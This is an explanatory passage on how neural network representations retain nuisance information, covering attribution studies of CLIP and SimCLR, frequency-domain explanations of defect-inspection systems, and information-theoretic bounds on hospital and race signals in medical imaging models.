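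Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these behaviors partly to the training objectives. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle often appears in both. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and printed words and faces help with this. Text may therefore be part of CLIP's primary task and become a nuisance only when someone reuses the network to classify trucks.

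### Maps of frequencies instead of positions

The same study offers a way to map properties that have no particular location. It examined systems that inspect factory products by measuring how far a picture is from pictures of flawless products. For a simple version that compares raw pixels, the attribution maps highlighted mostly the defects but also irrelevant background, and the highlighted positions alone did not explain why.

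Kauffmann and colleagues then inserted a *virtual layer*, which converts the picture into frequencies and back. The system's output stays the same, but LRP can stop between the two conversions and assign the scores to frequencies. Most of the background brightness came from high frequencies, which represent very fine detail.

In a test, switching to resizing software that smooths fine detail raised the share of missed defects from 4 to 26 percent, even though the pictures were arguably better. Blurring every picture before inspection largely solved the problem. PatchCore, a more advanced system that uses a frozen network's features, had a milder form of the same weakness, and blurring helped there too.

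A frequency map might work better than a spatial map for compression traces or staining. It would help less with race, because networks could recognise race from either coarse structure or fine detail.

### When the nuisance is related to the label

These studies agree with the controlled experiments in several respects. Glocker and colleagues could read race from a network with random weights, just as Hermann and Lampinen could read colour. Sex was easy to read from representations of chest X-rays, but removing it hardly affected the output, and the same was true of phrase boundaries in BERT.

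What real data lack is a nuisance that carries no information about the label. If a representation z determines the label y, the data processing inequality gives

I(z; n) ≥ I(y; n)

For a randomly pasted digit, the right-hand side is zero, so a representation can identify the object without containing any information about the digit. In de Jong and colleagues' dataset, five of the 25 combinations of centre and cancer type are missing, and the other 20 are equally common. Knowing the cancer type therefore provides about 0.25 of the 2.29 bits needed to identify the centre. Any representation that always identifies the cancer type must contain at least that much information about the centre.

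The models contained far more. *Fano's inequality* converts a readout's error rate into an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty. A readout from Virchow2 identified the centre with 95.7 percent accuracy, which leaves at most 0.34 bits of uncertainty, so the representation holds at least 1.9 bits about the centre. The cancer label can account for only a small part of this. Some of the rest could reflect biology, since hospitals treat different patients. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the hospital signature afterwards without losing medical information.

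The same calculation is harder for race. The recorded diagnoses predict race only weakly, but a network trained to diagnose disease may also detect the severity of an illness or unrecorded conditions. A readout could use these to predict race, and whether they count as nuisances depends on the diagnosis the network is supposed to make.

The nuisance is also harder to edit in real data. Nobody can change a patient's race in an X-ray the way one can replace a 7 with a 2. Pathologists can come closer by varying the stain and scanner under controlled conditions. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports such experiments on soft tissue tumours. Several foundation models were fairly robust to these changes, especially when the training data included a few slides with different stains. A hospital signature could still be readable from the models' representations, because a classifier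 need not use it.
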